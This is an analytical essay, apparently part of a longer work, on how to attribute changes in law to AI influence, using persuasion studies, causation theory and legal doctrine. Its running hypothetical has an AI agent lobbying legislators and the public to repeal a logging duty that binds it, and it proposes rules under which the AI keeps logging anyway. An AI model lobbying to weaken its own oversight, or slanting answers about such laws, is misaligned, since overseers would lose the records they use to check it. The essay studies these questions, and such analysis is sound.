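An AI can also influence a statute without dealing with anyone in the legislature. Many people now talk to chatbots about politics. If those conversations change their opinions, legislators may adjust their positions, and an amendment that would have failed may pass. To attribute the amendment to an AI, someone would have to trace the influence from conversations to opinions, from opinions to legislators' votes, and from votes to the wording of the law. The evidence is much better for the first of these steps than for the other two.

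### What a conversation does to an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. On average, the conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

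The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds and let the debaters practise against it.

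In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14 per cent of its original size. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the lasting effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter of the original. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

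*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbot conversations about candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Americans who talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked to one supporting Donald Trump. Those who talked to the Trump chatbot were in turn 2.2 points more likely to say they would vote for him. In Canada and Poland the differences were between 6 and 10 points. These figures compare groups that chatbots pulled in opposite directions. The American shifts from before to after the conversation were only 2.1 and 1.4 points. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

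Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelics. A ballot question makes it easier to trace a change in opinion to a law, because voters decide on the law themselves and no legislator has to interpret what they want.

All these participants had agreed to be studied. In the election experiments they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot without being paid. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of a conversation fairly well, but they don't show how many such conversations take place.

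### Do legislators follow?

Policy tends to follow public opinion, but slowly. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw 2017) examined the American states from 1936 to 2014. The more liberal a state's public was, the more its policies later moved in a liberal direction, especially on social issues. Small changes added up to large ones over many years. Changes in which party held power accounted for only a fraction of the response, which suggests that much of it came from officials who stayed in office and adapted.

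This makes attribution harder in two ways. First, an official's gradual change of mind leaves no record comparable to an election's vote count, and she may not know what caused it. Second, if most of a single conversation's effect fades within a year and policy takes many years to respond, little of that effect may remain by the time it could influence policy. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that for future research.

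Caughey and Warshaw's finding is also about the general direction of policy. It doesn't establish that a small shift in opinion on one technical subject affects whether one amendment passes. Most people probably have no opinion on how long AI agents should keep logs, so legislators may respond mainly to the few who contact them.

AI can increase that number without changing anyone's opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed attitudes and how much it increased signing. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support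 the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who did. A campaign of this kind might prompt many people to write to a legislator without changing opinion polls, so anyone who looked for the AI's influence only in the polls would miss it.

An AI can also write the letters itself. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this on more than 7,000 state legislators. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they produced 32,000 emails on six issues, including guns, taxes and health care. Students wrote half of them and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that reply rates differed by 2 per cent overall and did not differ on three of the issues.

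Kreps told The Hill, in *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, that replies indicate legislators' priorities because their time is limited. Kreps added that other research has found that letters help set the agenda. The experiment suggests that legislators give an AI's letter about as much attention as a student's. But it measured replies, not votes, so it can't show whether letters would move a legislator from no to yes, or how many it would take.

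Public comments on proposed regulations raise a similar problem. American agencies generally have to invite comments before they make a rule, and they keep the comments on file, so researchers could search them for AI-written text. But the number of comments is a poor measure of influence, because an official who has to answer each serious objection may learn as much from one comment as from a thousand copies of it.

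Even when public pressure moves a legislature, it seldom determines the wording of the law. Voters might persuade their representatives that the rules for AI agents are too strict without having a view on whether to repeal the logging duty or shorten it from five years to one. Sponsors, committees and drafters usually make that choice. An AI that changed public opinion may therefore have caused some relaxation of the duty without causing the particular amendment that passed.

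### Multiplying the uncertainties

Suppose, using invented numbers, that conversations with an AI system move opinion by 5 points among the people who have them, that 10 per cent of the public has them, and that 40 per cent of the effect lasts until the legislature votes. Average opinion then moves by 5 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that close to 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month and 14 per cent after five to ten months. At 14 per cent, the shift would be 0.07 points.

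Even the larger figure would be very hard to observe. If it were a change of 0.2 percentage points in support for an amendment, surveys before and after would each need about 480,000 respondents just to reduce the margin of error to the size of the change. Researchers still couldn't tell from the surveys what had caused it.

If each extra point of public support adds half a vote, on average, in the chamber of 101, the AI's 0.2 points add a tenth of a vote, or roughly a one in ten chance that it moved a single member. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the amendment passes by exactly one vote, the chance that the AI decided the result is about 1 in 200.

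Nobody knows any of these inputs precisely. The table gives each one a range, also invented, and shows how the uncertainty grows as the ranges are multiplied.

| Input | Assumed range | Running result | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift among people who have the conversation | 2 to 10 points | 2 to 10 points | 5 |
| Share of the public who have it | 2 to 20% | 0.04 to 2 points | 50 |
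| Share of the effect that lasts | 15 to 40% | 0.006 to 0.8 points | 133 |
| Votes won per point of support | 0.1 to 2 | 0.0006 to 1.6 votes | 2,667 |

The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and a comparable range for the final result is about 0.004 to 0.26 votes, still nearly a 70-fold difference. But the errors may well be related. For example, on a subject that few people care about, conversations will probably be rare and legislators may also pay less attention to public opinion.

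Experiments can narrow the range for the first input and, with enough follow-up surveys, the third. Usage records might help with the second. The number of votes won per point has the widest range here. It is also the hardest input to estimate, because nobody can randomly assign public opinion to legislatures.

### One member, many chatbots

The but-for test, the NESS test and degrees of responsibility would all be hard to apply to public opinion even if the exact figures were known. Suppose a member votes for whatever at least half of her district wants. Without AI, 49 per cent of the district would have supported ending the logging duty. Conversations with AI systems raise this to 53 per cent, and she votes yes. The AI systems together changed her vote, but the results for any one system depend on how the four points are divided among them.

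| How the four points are counted | But-for cause of her vote? | NESS cause? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, 4 points | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Two systems, 2 points each | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Ten systems, 0.4 points each | No | Yes | 1/8 |
| 4,000 conversations, each persuading one of the district's 100,000 people | No | Yes | 1/3,001 |

With ten systems, removing one leaves support at 52.6 per cent, so the member still votes yes and no system is a but-for cause. Removing a system of that size would change the vote only if support were just above 50 per cent. At 50.2 per cent, for example, removing any of the ten would reduce support to 49.8, so all ten would be but-for causes. Whether the test identifies all of the systems or none therefore depends on a few points of support, which an ordinary poll can't measure reliably because a survey of 1,000 people has a margin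 of error of about three points.

Under the NESS test, all ten systems are causes in either case. When support reaches 53 per cent, adding the effect of any three systems to the original 49 per cent is enough for a yes vote, but adding only two is not. A system that persuaded only one resident is also a cause, because that resident and 49,999 other supporters make up exactly half the district.

The test becomes broader still if, as with members' votes, it also applies to how each resident formed her opinion. Nearly every AI system that gave a future supporter arguments for ending the duty could then count as a cause, as could newspapers, friends and relatives. The human sources have no duty to discount anything, but a popular chatbot would have to discount most amendments that people had discussed with it.

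The NESS test is harder to apply to real members, who don't follow such an exact rule. If public support only makes a yes vote more likely, no level of support is sufficient for one, and Fumerton and Kress's objection about determinism applies.

The degrees of responsibility range from 1 to 1/3,001 for the same four points of influence. A threshold of 1/5 would include two large systems but exclude ten small ones. In the chamber, the member is a natural unit because the voting rules count members one at a time. Public opinion has no such unit, so one could count by developer, model, product or conversation, and a developer could change the result by giving two versions of a model different names.

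One way around this is to ask whether the member would have voted yes without any of the AI systems. In this example she would not have, no matter how the four points are divided. But for a real law, this means imagining a public that never used chatbots, whose members would have read, searched and argued with other people instead. Some of those people would have been persuasive too. In the comparison with elite debaters, replacing the AI with a human would have reduced the effect by only 4.6 points. It would also be odd to make a system discount an amendment because a rival's chatbot had promoted it, especially if the system itself had argued against the amendment.

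### Should truthful answers count as influence?

Suppose a citizen asks a chatbot what the logging duty involves. It accurately tells her how long companies must keep logs, what this costs them and how investigators use the records. She decides the duty is excessive and writes to her representative.

If a person would have kept her old opinion without an AI's answer, the answer made a difference, whether or not the AI intended it to. In the persuasion experiments, informing people was hard to separate from influencing them, because supplying information was the most effective way to change their attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and that ordinary exchanges about politics can shift their views.

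There is still a strong case for leaving such answers out. The idea that a free and informed decision breaks the chain of causation was doubtful for members who missed a hidden clause, but it is more convincing here because an accurate answer makes the citizen better informed. A legislature is supposed to respond to people who understand its laws. Counting the answers could also leave the public knowing less about the laws that apply to AI, because a developer that wanted its agents to benefit from future amendments would have a reason to stop its chatbots from discussing those laws.

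The but-for test would often rule out a chatbot's answer as a cause of a change in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots raised political knowledge about as effectively as people's own internet searches. If a citizen would have found the same facts with a search engine and reacted to them in the same way, her opinion is due to the facts rather than the chatbot.

The argument for counting truthful answers as AI influence is that a repeal gives the AI the same freedom whether its statements were true or false. True statements can also mislead. A chatbot could describe in detail the cost of keeping logs without mentioning the accidents that logs had helped to explain. This slant would hardly matter in one answer but might if it were repeated in millions of conversations.

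An exemption for truthful answers would also need somebody to check them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but about 30 per cent were inaccurate in the conditions predicted to be most persuasive. The people in the conversations could not be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

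A reasonable compromise might exempt an answer if it is accurate, responds to what the person asked, and treats the law as it would treat a similar law that doesn't affect AI. A developer or outside tester could check the last condition by asking the same model about a law that requires lorry drivers to keep logbooks. If the model explained the safety benefits of logbooks but only the drawbacks of AI logs, its answers about AI logs would count as influence. This test is based on the AI's conduct, so nobody has to trace an opinion through a district and a legislature.

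The AI would still benefit if even-handed answers led the public to want the duty repealed. That seems acceptable, since the alternative is to discount a law because voters understood it. A more serious weakness is that the comparison can't detect a slant that applies to both laws, so a model whose answers were equally dismissive of lorry drivers' logbooks and AI logs would pass.

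## What if the AI only made an amendment come sooner?

In version B, the amendment would have fallen three votes short without the AI. But sponsors often bring back a proposal that narrowly fails. Suppose this sponsor would have tried again every year until it passed. Without the AI, the logging duty would still have ended, but in a later year. Under the but-for test, the AI is then a cause of the duty ending this year, but not of it ending at all.

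An AI hastens an outcome if it makes it happen earlier than it otherwise would have. If hastening counts as causing, an AI that brought the repeal of its logging duty forward by a year might have to keep logs indefinitely. If it doesn't, the AI could stop logging at once, even if the duty would otherwise have lasted another decade.

### Rain, lightning and a postponed seminar

Philosophers have argued about hastening since Bennett's *Event-causation* (1987), which describes a forest that gets heavy rain in April and thunderstorms in May and June. Lightning sets it alight in June, but without the rain it would have burned in May. The rain delayed the fire, but it seems wrong to say the rain caused it. People readily call lightning the cause of a fire without asking whether the forest would have burned some other year. Bennett concluded that we usually treat things that hasten an event as causes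 of it, but not things that delay it. On his account, causing a fire means making something burn "at a certain time rather than later or never".

Lawrence Lombard argued that an event's time is essential to it, so a fire in May could not have been the same fire as one in June. On that view, this year's repeal and next year's are different events, and the AI is a but-for cause of this year's no matter how soon next year's would have followed. The view has a strange result if an AI argues against the repeal and delays the vote from March to October. The October repeal would not have occurred without the AI, so the AI would have to discount an amendment it had tried to stop.

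Bennett's asymmetry avoids this result, and it suits a discount rule because hastening a repeal frees the AI from the duty sooner, while delaying it does not. But he thought the asymmetry refuted but-for accounts of what causes particular events. Suppose that in one scenario, an AI's lobbying gets the repeal passed in March instead of October. In another, an opponent's objection delays it from March to October. Each scenario is what would have happened without the intervention in the other. A but-for account can't say both that the lobbying caused the March repeal, which requires the two repeals to be different events, and that the objection did not cause the October repeal, which requires them to be the same event.

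One solution Bennett mentions is to apply the test to states of affairs instead of events. This works well for laws. The question becomes whether the duty would have been in force on any given day without the AI, so nobody has to decide whether a later repeal would have been the same repeal.

David Lewis also thought there was no settled answer to whether an event would be the same event if it happened at another time. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), he describes moving a seminar talk from October to December because he wanted that very event to happen. But we say that hanging caused the outlaw Ned Kelly's death, although he would eventually have died of something else. L.A. Paul had proposed that one event depends causally on another if, without the other, it would have happened later or not at all. Lewis extended this to any difference in when or how the event happened, so whatever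 delays an event also counts as a cause. He counted the doctors who kept Kelly alive for the hangman as joint causes of Kelly's actual death.

Lewis's account would count an AI as a cause of an amendment if it changed the date of the vote by a day. Lewis recognised that his account admits many trivial causes, and replied that we can often neglect tiny differences and that influence comes in degrees. For a discount rule, the most useful measure of degree is how much earlier the repeal came because of the AI.

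Making an event happen sooner doesn't always seem to cause it. The philosopher Penelope Mackie, who questioned Bennett's asymmetry in 1992, discussed a lever that sends a train down a slightly shorter track. Pulling the lever makes the train arrive sooner, but it sounds odd to say that it causes the arrival. An AI that persuades a committee chair to hold an agreed vote on Tuesday instead of Thursday is similar. If the discount lasts only as long as the time gained, it hardly matters whether this counts as causing the repeal, because the AI has to keep logs for only two more days.

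The AI's conduct needs a different standard. If it had not spoken to a member on Monday, it might have spoken to her on Tuesday with the same result. McDonnell argues in *The Non-Occurrence of Events* that a simple counterfactual account should use different standards for a cause not occurring and for an effect not occurring. Lewis observes that we normally imagine a cause removed completely, with no near-copy left in its place. A discount rule should therefore remove the AI's whole campaign rather than postpone it by a day, but should still count a modest change in the date of the repeal.

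### A discount that lapses

The natural remedy is to make the AI keep logs until the date when the duty would have ended without the AI's influence. This applies the idea of baseline law over time. If the chamber would otherwise have passed a compromise in the third year that cut the retention period from five years to one, the AI would follow the five-year period until then and the one-year period afterwards.

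Usually nobody knows when the amendment would have passed without the AI, so the AI has to use probabilities. Suppose the amendment had a 20 per cent chance of passing each year without the AI. The chance that it would still not be law after t years is 0.8^t, which is 51 per cent after three years, 33 per cent after five and 11 per cent after ten. If the AI stops keeping logs once the amendment would more likely than not have passed, it keeps them for four years. If it waits until there is less than a 5 per cent chance that the duty would still exist, it keeps them for 14.

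Both periods depend heavily on the assumed annual rate.

| Chance of passing each year without the AI | Still not law after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Whole years until passage is more likely than not | Whole years until the chance of "still not law" is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 14 | 59 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 7 | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 4 | 14 |
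| 40% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% | 2 | 6 |

Few people could confidently say whether a bill's annual chance of passing was 5 or 10 per cent, but under the more-likely-than-not rule, that makes a difference of seven years of logs.

Averaging the possible annual rates first gives the wrong answer. Suppose the AI thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5 or 35 per cent. Using the average of 20 per cent gives the duty an 11 per cent chance of still existing after ten years, but the correct figure is 31 per cent. Nearly all of that 31 per cent comes from the possibility that the rate is 5 per cent, in which case the duty would probably have survived. If the rate is 35 per cent, the duty would almost certainly have gone by then.

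The formula also assumes that a repeal has the same chance of passing each year and that, once passed, it is never reversed. Elections make the first assumption doubtful. If the same members sit for four years and most of them oppose the repeal, its chance of passing might be close to zero until the next election and high right after. A discount tied to that election would fit this case better than one based on an annual rate.

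### When early success changes later politics

Once the AI's amendment has passed, nobody normally votes on it again, so the AI can't observe when it would have passed without the AI's help. Later events provide some evidence, but the amendment may have influenced them.

Suppose that three years after the repeal, polls and members' speeches suggest that a repeal would have had a 40 per cent chance of passing each year. At that rate, there is a 22 per cent chance that the duty would still exist, and the AI may stop logging. But the early repeal may itself have increased support for repeal. Companies dismantled their logging systems and would now have to pay to rebuild them, members who voted yes have a decision to defend, and the public has got used to the change. If the yearly chance would have stayed at 20 per cent without the early repeal, there is a 51 per cent chance that the duty would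 still exist, and the AI should still be logging.

The bias can also run the other way. Members might turn against the repeal after a serious accident that investigators cannot explain because there are no logs. If the duty had still been in force, the logs might have explained the accident, and support for repeal might have kept growing.

One answer is to estimate the rate just before the AI began lobbying and never revise it. This excludes whatever the AI's success changed, but it also excludes news that had nothing to do with the AI, such as an election fought over housing that replaced 20 members. It might be better to update the estimate only on events that the repeal is unlikely to have affected. Comparisons with similar legislatures where the AI did not lobby could also help, though those legislatures may have copied the early repeal.

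### What inevitable discovery requires

American criminal courts use a related idea when police obtain evidence unlawfully. The leading case is *Nix v. Williams* (1984, reproduced by FindLaw). In December 1968, a ten-year-old girl disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa. Robert Williams surrendered to police in another city, and officers promised his lawyer that they would not question him on the drive back. A detective talked to him anyway, and Williams led the officers to the girl's body. The U.S. Supreme Court had earlier ruled that the detective's conduct violated Williams's right to a lawyer. In *Nix*, it had to decide whether prosecutors could still use evidence about the body.

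The court allowed it because searchers would have found the body anyway. About 200 volunteers were working west through the area in a grid, told to check ditches and culverts. Their leaders suspended the search when Williams agreed to cooperate. One team was then two and a half miles from the body, which lay beside a culvert. A witness estimated that the searchers would have found it in another three to five hours.

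"Inevitable" overstates the standard of proof. *Nix v. Williams (Williams II)*, as quoted by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, requires the prosecution to show by a preponderance of the evidence that lawful means would ultimately have revealed the information. Under the formula above, four years at a 20 per cent annual rate could arguably meet that standard. But the prosecutors in *Nix* described a particular search, with maps, instructions and a route, rather than just citing how often search parties succeed. The equivalent evidence in an AI case would be a rival bill with a sponsor, a committee hearing date and a reliable vote count.

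Later courts have not always required an independent investigation to be under way. Farb, in *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, describes a state case in which officers illegally searched a home and found documents about the purchase of a pistol. The court accepted that a routine check at a pawn shop would have turned up duplicates, and held that the state need not always show that such an investigation had already begun. Bloom (1992), in *Inevitable Discovery*, calls the exception speculative and argues that lower courts have expanded it beyond what the Supreme Court envisioned. Applied to legislation, the looser version would let an AI claim that somebody was bound to introduce a repeal eventually, and it could make the same claim about many amendments. It would be safer to require that a bill was already moving through the legislature, especially when the AI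 is judging its own influence.

The two situations also differ in how much the delay would have mattered. In *Nix*, a few hours would have made almost no difference, since freezing weather would have preserved the body, and the court admitted the evidence outright. Applying the doctrine literally would let an AI stop logging on the day of the vote if it could prove that the duty would have ended three years later anyway. That would give the AI three years without the duty, so the proof should only let it stop logging once those three years have passed.

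The court said that police should end up in "the same, not a worse, position" as if they had done nothing wrong. A discount that lapses on the right date leaves an AI in the same position as if it had never lobbied, while one that lasts longer leaves it worse off.

*The End and the Beginning of Animus* (Hayashi 2023) gives a reason a rule-maker might sometimes want that. Its game-theoretic model has a legislature that may pass unequal laws out of hostility to a group or for legitimate reasons, and a court that can't tell which. If they interact only once, the court can't deter hostile laws without also deterring legitimate ones. If they interact repeatedly, it can deter only the hostile ones by letting a finding of hostility taint similar later laws for a suitable length of time.

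A discount could likewise last for a fixed period, such as ten years, chosen for its effect on AI lobbying. Nobody would then have to estimate when the repeal would otherwise have happened. But Hayashi's court is trying to deter wrongdoing, and lawful lobbying isn't wrong. A long fixed period might also discourage an AI from giving legislators useful advice. A fixed period seems easier to justify as a fallback when nobody can produce a credible estimate.

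### Does re-enactment end the discount?

A later legislature might vote for the amendment again. Compared with a forecast, that would seem to be better evidence that the amendment would have passed without the AI. American lawyers have debated a similar question about laws with racist origins. *Discriminatory Taint* (Murray, 2022) recounts how Louisiana adopted a rule for racist reasons that let juries convict without being unanimous, then reaffirmed it 76 years later on neutral grounds. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) because the Constitution requires unanimous verdicts for serious crimes, so the outcome didn't depend on whether the reaffirmation had made up for the rule's racist origin.

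The general question remains open. According to Araiza (2023), Rebecca Aviel calls the practice "second-bite lawmaking" and finds that Supreme Court doctrine supports different answers. Murray defines taint as an objective relationship between an earlier policy and a similar later one, which can persist even if the later lawmakers meant no harm. Murray also distinguishes purging a taint from laundering it. Murray's approach transfers fairly well to AI, because a discount rule also depends on whether the later law owes its content to the AI's earlier success, rather than on anyone's bad motives.

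Two southern states show why the wording of the second vote matters. Mississippi's constitution takes the vote away from people convicted of certain listed crimes. In 1968, voters approved the legislature's proposal to add murder and rape to the list. A federal appeals court treated this as a re-enactment of the whole section, in an opinion published by FindLaw. But rejecting the changes would have left the old list in force, so approving them did not show that voters would have chosen that list afresh. In Alabama, the Supreme Court had struck down the state's "moral turpitude" provision in *Hunter v. Underwood*, so the state would have had no such provision if it had not chosen to adopt a new version, limited to felonies, about a decade later.

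A legislature reviewing the AI's amendment would be closer to Mississippi's position. The repeal is already law, so it stays if members do nothing. Their inaction is therefore weak evidence that they would have passed it themselves, and so is a vote on a revised code of laws that happens to include it.

Even a direct vote that appears to reaffirm the amendment may still reflect the AI's original influence. Suppose opponents in version B move to restore the logging duty a year later, and every member votes as before. The motion fails by 49 to 52, but the 52 include the four members the AI persuaded. Without their change of mind, the motion would have passed by 53 to 48. If an election had replaced those four and the new chamber kept the repeal by 60 to 41, with no AI involved, the case for ending the discount would be much stronger.

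Chin (2025) proposes that courts consider whether a state or other jurisdiction has made a good-faith effort to look for racist laws still on its books. A similar condition for AI would require the legislature to know what part the AI played and to examine the amendment with that in mind. This would exclude a re-enactment passed without thought, but it can't undo three years in which companies got used to operating without logs.

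A legislature could reduce the problem from the start by having the amendment expire after, say, four years. The duty would then return unless supporters of the repeal again found 51 votes to end it. If they did so without the AI's help, the AI could stop logging.

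## Should the discount fall on a whole statute or on single provisions?

Legislatures often vote on many changes at once, and an AI may have influenced only one of them. The AI could then ignore either that provision or the whole statute.

### A bill with ten provisions

Suppose a bill with nine provisions comes before the 101-member chamber with the support of 46 members, five short of a majority. One provision lets an AI agent sign contracts worth up to $10,000 without a person's approval, up from $1,000. Another requires agents to tell customers that they are machines. The other seven fund roads and court buildings.

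An AI agent persuades the committee chair to add a tenth provision, which repeals the logging duty. Only 30 members would have voted for the repeal by itself. Six of them had opposed the bill but support it with the repeal added, and the 46 members who already supported the bill accept the repeal to get the other nine provisions. The bill passes by 52 to 49.

| | Must the agent keep logs? | Largest contract without approval | Must it tell customers it is a machine? |
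|---|---|---|---|
| Law before the bill | Yes | $1,000 | No |
| Law after the bill | No | $10,000 | Yes |
| AI discounts the tenth provision only | Yes | $10,000 | Yes |
| AI discounts the whole statute | Yes | $1,000 | Yes |

If the agent discounts only the tenth provision, it keeps its new freedom to sign contracts, which it gained only through its own influence. Without that influence, the other nine provisions would have failed by 46 to 55. Discounting the whole statute removes this benefit, but it also discards work the agent had no part in. Other people wrote the contract provision, and 46 members backed it before the agent approached anyone. Applied literally, a whole-statute discount would also require the agent to act as if a new road grant did not exist, so it could not help a county apply for one. A whole-statute discount should therefore reach only the provisions that loosen the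 agent's own duties. In either case, the agent must tell customers that it is a machine, because a discount never removes a duty.

The but-for test settles the choice here, since the repeal and the contract provision both depended on the AI. If 55 members had supported the original nine provisions, the bill would have passed by 61 to 40 with the repeal and by 55 to 46 without it, so under this test the AI would have caused only the repeal. The NESS test attributes all ten provisions to the AI in both cases, because the six votes it won and 45 others make a majority. The AI's degree of responsibility can also differ between provisions of the same statute. In the 61 to 40 vote, it is 1 for the repeal, assuming nobody else would have added it, but 1/6 for the contract provision, because five other members would have to switch before the AI's six votes decided the result.

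These calculations depend on how many members would have voted for the nine provisions alone, which legislatures rarely record. Even a reliable count of 46 might not show that the provisions needed the repeal to pass, because a sponsor five votes short could have won over the six members by offering them roads in their districts instead.

### What a missing clause does to the rest

Ignoring one provision can change what the others mean. If the AI suggested the bill's definition of "agent", ignoring that definition leaves the term undefined wherever the bill uses it, and the AI would have to supply its own definition.

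Exceptions cause a different problem, because members may accept a strict rule only because of its exception. Suppose a new rule requires agents to get approval for every payment, with an AI-proposed exception for payments under $100. Without the exception, an agent would need approval to buy a bus ticket, which probably no member intended.

Provisions can also replace one another. If the bill repeals the logging duty and introduces monthly inspections instead, an agent that ignores only the repeal has to keep logs and undergo inspections, even though the members chose one in place of the other. The combination may be tolerable as a precaution, but it isn't the baseline law.

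There are more than a thousand ways to remove provisions from a statute that has ten, and the legislature voted on none of the resulting versions. Ignoring the whole statute avoids mismatched parts, provided the old law is still workable.

### How American courts decide what to keep

Judges face a similar choice when they find part of a statute unconstitutional. They use the doctrine of severability to decide whether the rest can stand. Under the traditional American test, they consider what the legislature would have done without a particular clause, although the leading cases don't involve AI or lobbying.

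The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987) concerned a 1978 law that deregulated air travel. To protect workers who lost their jobs as a result, Congress required airlines to hire them before other applicants. It also let either house of Congress veto the Labor Department's regulations for the programme. The court had already ruled such vetoes unconstitutional, and 14 airlines argued that the hiring duty had to be struck down along with the veto.

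The justices unanimously disagreed. Under their test, judges must remove an invalid provision and keep the rest if it can work as law, unless Congress would not have enacted the rest alone. The court cited a 1922 case in which the valid and invalid parts of a statute were so intertwined that judges would have had to rewrite it.

The justices looked at the text and the debates to decide what Congress would have done. The hiring duty was detailed enough to need few regulations, so there was little for Congress to veto. The Senate had voted 85 to 7 against deleting the whole protection programme. No senator mentioned the veto on the floor, and the House had passed its own version without one. The court found one comment about the veto in all the deliberations, from a representative who routinely supported such provisions.

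The same test leads to the opposite result for the ten-provision bill. The repeal was central to the bargain, and six members changed sides because of it, so the other nine provisions should fall too. But the test allows only two outcomes, because judges ask whether Congress would have enacted the remaining text, not whether it would have agreed on a different one, such as a compromise that shortened the logging period.

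By 2020 several U.S. Supreme Court justices had lost confidence in this kind of inquiry. Congress banned almost all automated calls to mobile phones in 1991, and in 2015 it added an exception for calls that collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants, Inc.* (2020), political groups argued that the exception favoured debt collectors' speech over theirs and asked the court to strike down the whole ban. Six justices found the exception unconstitutional, and seven agreed that, given that ruling, the court should strike down only the exception.

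Justice Kavanaugh, writing for three of the nine justices on this issue, said that asking what Congress would have enacted often leads to "an analytical dead end", because judges are poorly equipped to "imaginatively reconstruct" an earlier Congress's intentions. He would follow any clause in the statute specifying what happens if part of it is invalid. Without such a clause, he would presume that the rest survives. Otherwise, he wrote, judges would have no principled way to decide how much to strike down. Because the exception came from a 2015 budget act that made many unrelated changes, judges might have to consider striking down parts of that act too.

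Critics have attacked both the older test and its replacement. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objects that Kavanaugh praises close attention to the text of severability clauses but has no text to rely on when Congress wrote no such clause. *Severability, Checks & Balances, and Executive Power*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticises judges for considering one statute at a time. Congress might have accepted one programme without a veto, but it seems less likely to have given the executive so much power across many statutes without any. A discount rule has the same weakness, because an AI could make a defensible decision about each clause and still end up following a body of law that no legislature would have chosen.

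The presumption also does not always save the rest of a law. At the Federalist Society's *Severability and Article III Powers* panel, the law professor William Baude recalled that a major federal gambling law had been held inseverable in 2018. *Severability First Principles* (Baude 2023) treats Congress's hypothetical intent as only one possible source of "fallback law", the law that determines what applies when part of a statute fails. A legislature that expected AI agents to influence a bill could write fallback law for them in advance. For example, it could state that any agent that had helped to secure the logging repeal must also keep to the old contract limit. The agent could then follow the text instead of guessing at legislative bargains.

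Kavanaugh's presumption rests partly on the view that judges should not disturb more of Congress's work than necessary. In *Barr*, Justice Gorsuch objected that removing the exception harmed debt collectors who were not part of the case. Both concerns matter less for a discount, which binds only the AI that did the lobbying.

But reconstructing a bargain is at least as hard for an AI as for a judge, and the AI has an interest in the answer. A sensible default might be to discount only the single provision, and to include others that loosen the AI's duties only when there is good evidence that they needed the votes that provision won. Such evidence would include members' statements that they switched because of the repeal.

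### Laws inside other laws

Bundles are common enough, at least in the US Congress, that the choice of unit would often matter. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) compared the text of bills that seemed to die with the text of enacted laws. It calls bills that become law inside other bills "hitchhikers", and found that more Senate bills pass as hitchhikers on House laws than on their own. According to the researchers' summary in LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, hitchhikers are about half of all bills that become law. They counted only complete bills inserted into laws of the same Congress, so the total amount of borrowed text is larger.

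Congress seems to be enacting more bills inside larger measures. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, studied 30 years of legislation and concluded that more bills now become law inside other measures than by themselves. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) found that, among Senate bills that got beyond committee, the number enacted inside larger packages rose from 36 in the 2017–2019 Congress to 102 in the 2021–2023 Congress. Still, 29 per cent of the bills in this group became law by themselves and 18 per cent inside packages, so which route is more common depends on which bills one counts.

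The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, started as a seven-page bill about mortgage assistance for service personnel and ended up about 900 pages long. In a separate study that the LegBranch post describes, Wilkerson and other researchers compared the law's sections with those of every bill that failed in the same Congress and found hundreds of connections. Under a whole-statute discount, an AI that had influenced one section would have to examine all of those pages for anything that loosened the AI's duties.

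The act also included many proposals that Republicans had made first, including rules on nursing homes, yet no Republican voted for it. Adding a provision that some members like does not necessarily win their votes. This supports the single-provision default, because finding an AI's clause in a package is only weak evidence that the package needed the clause to pass.

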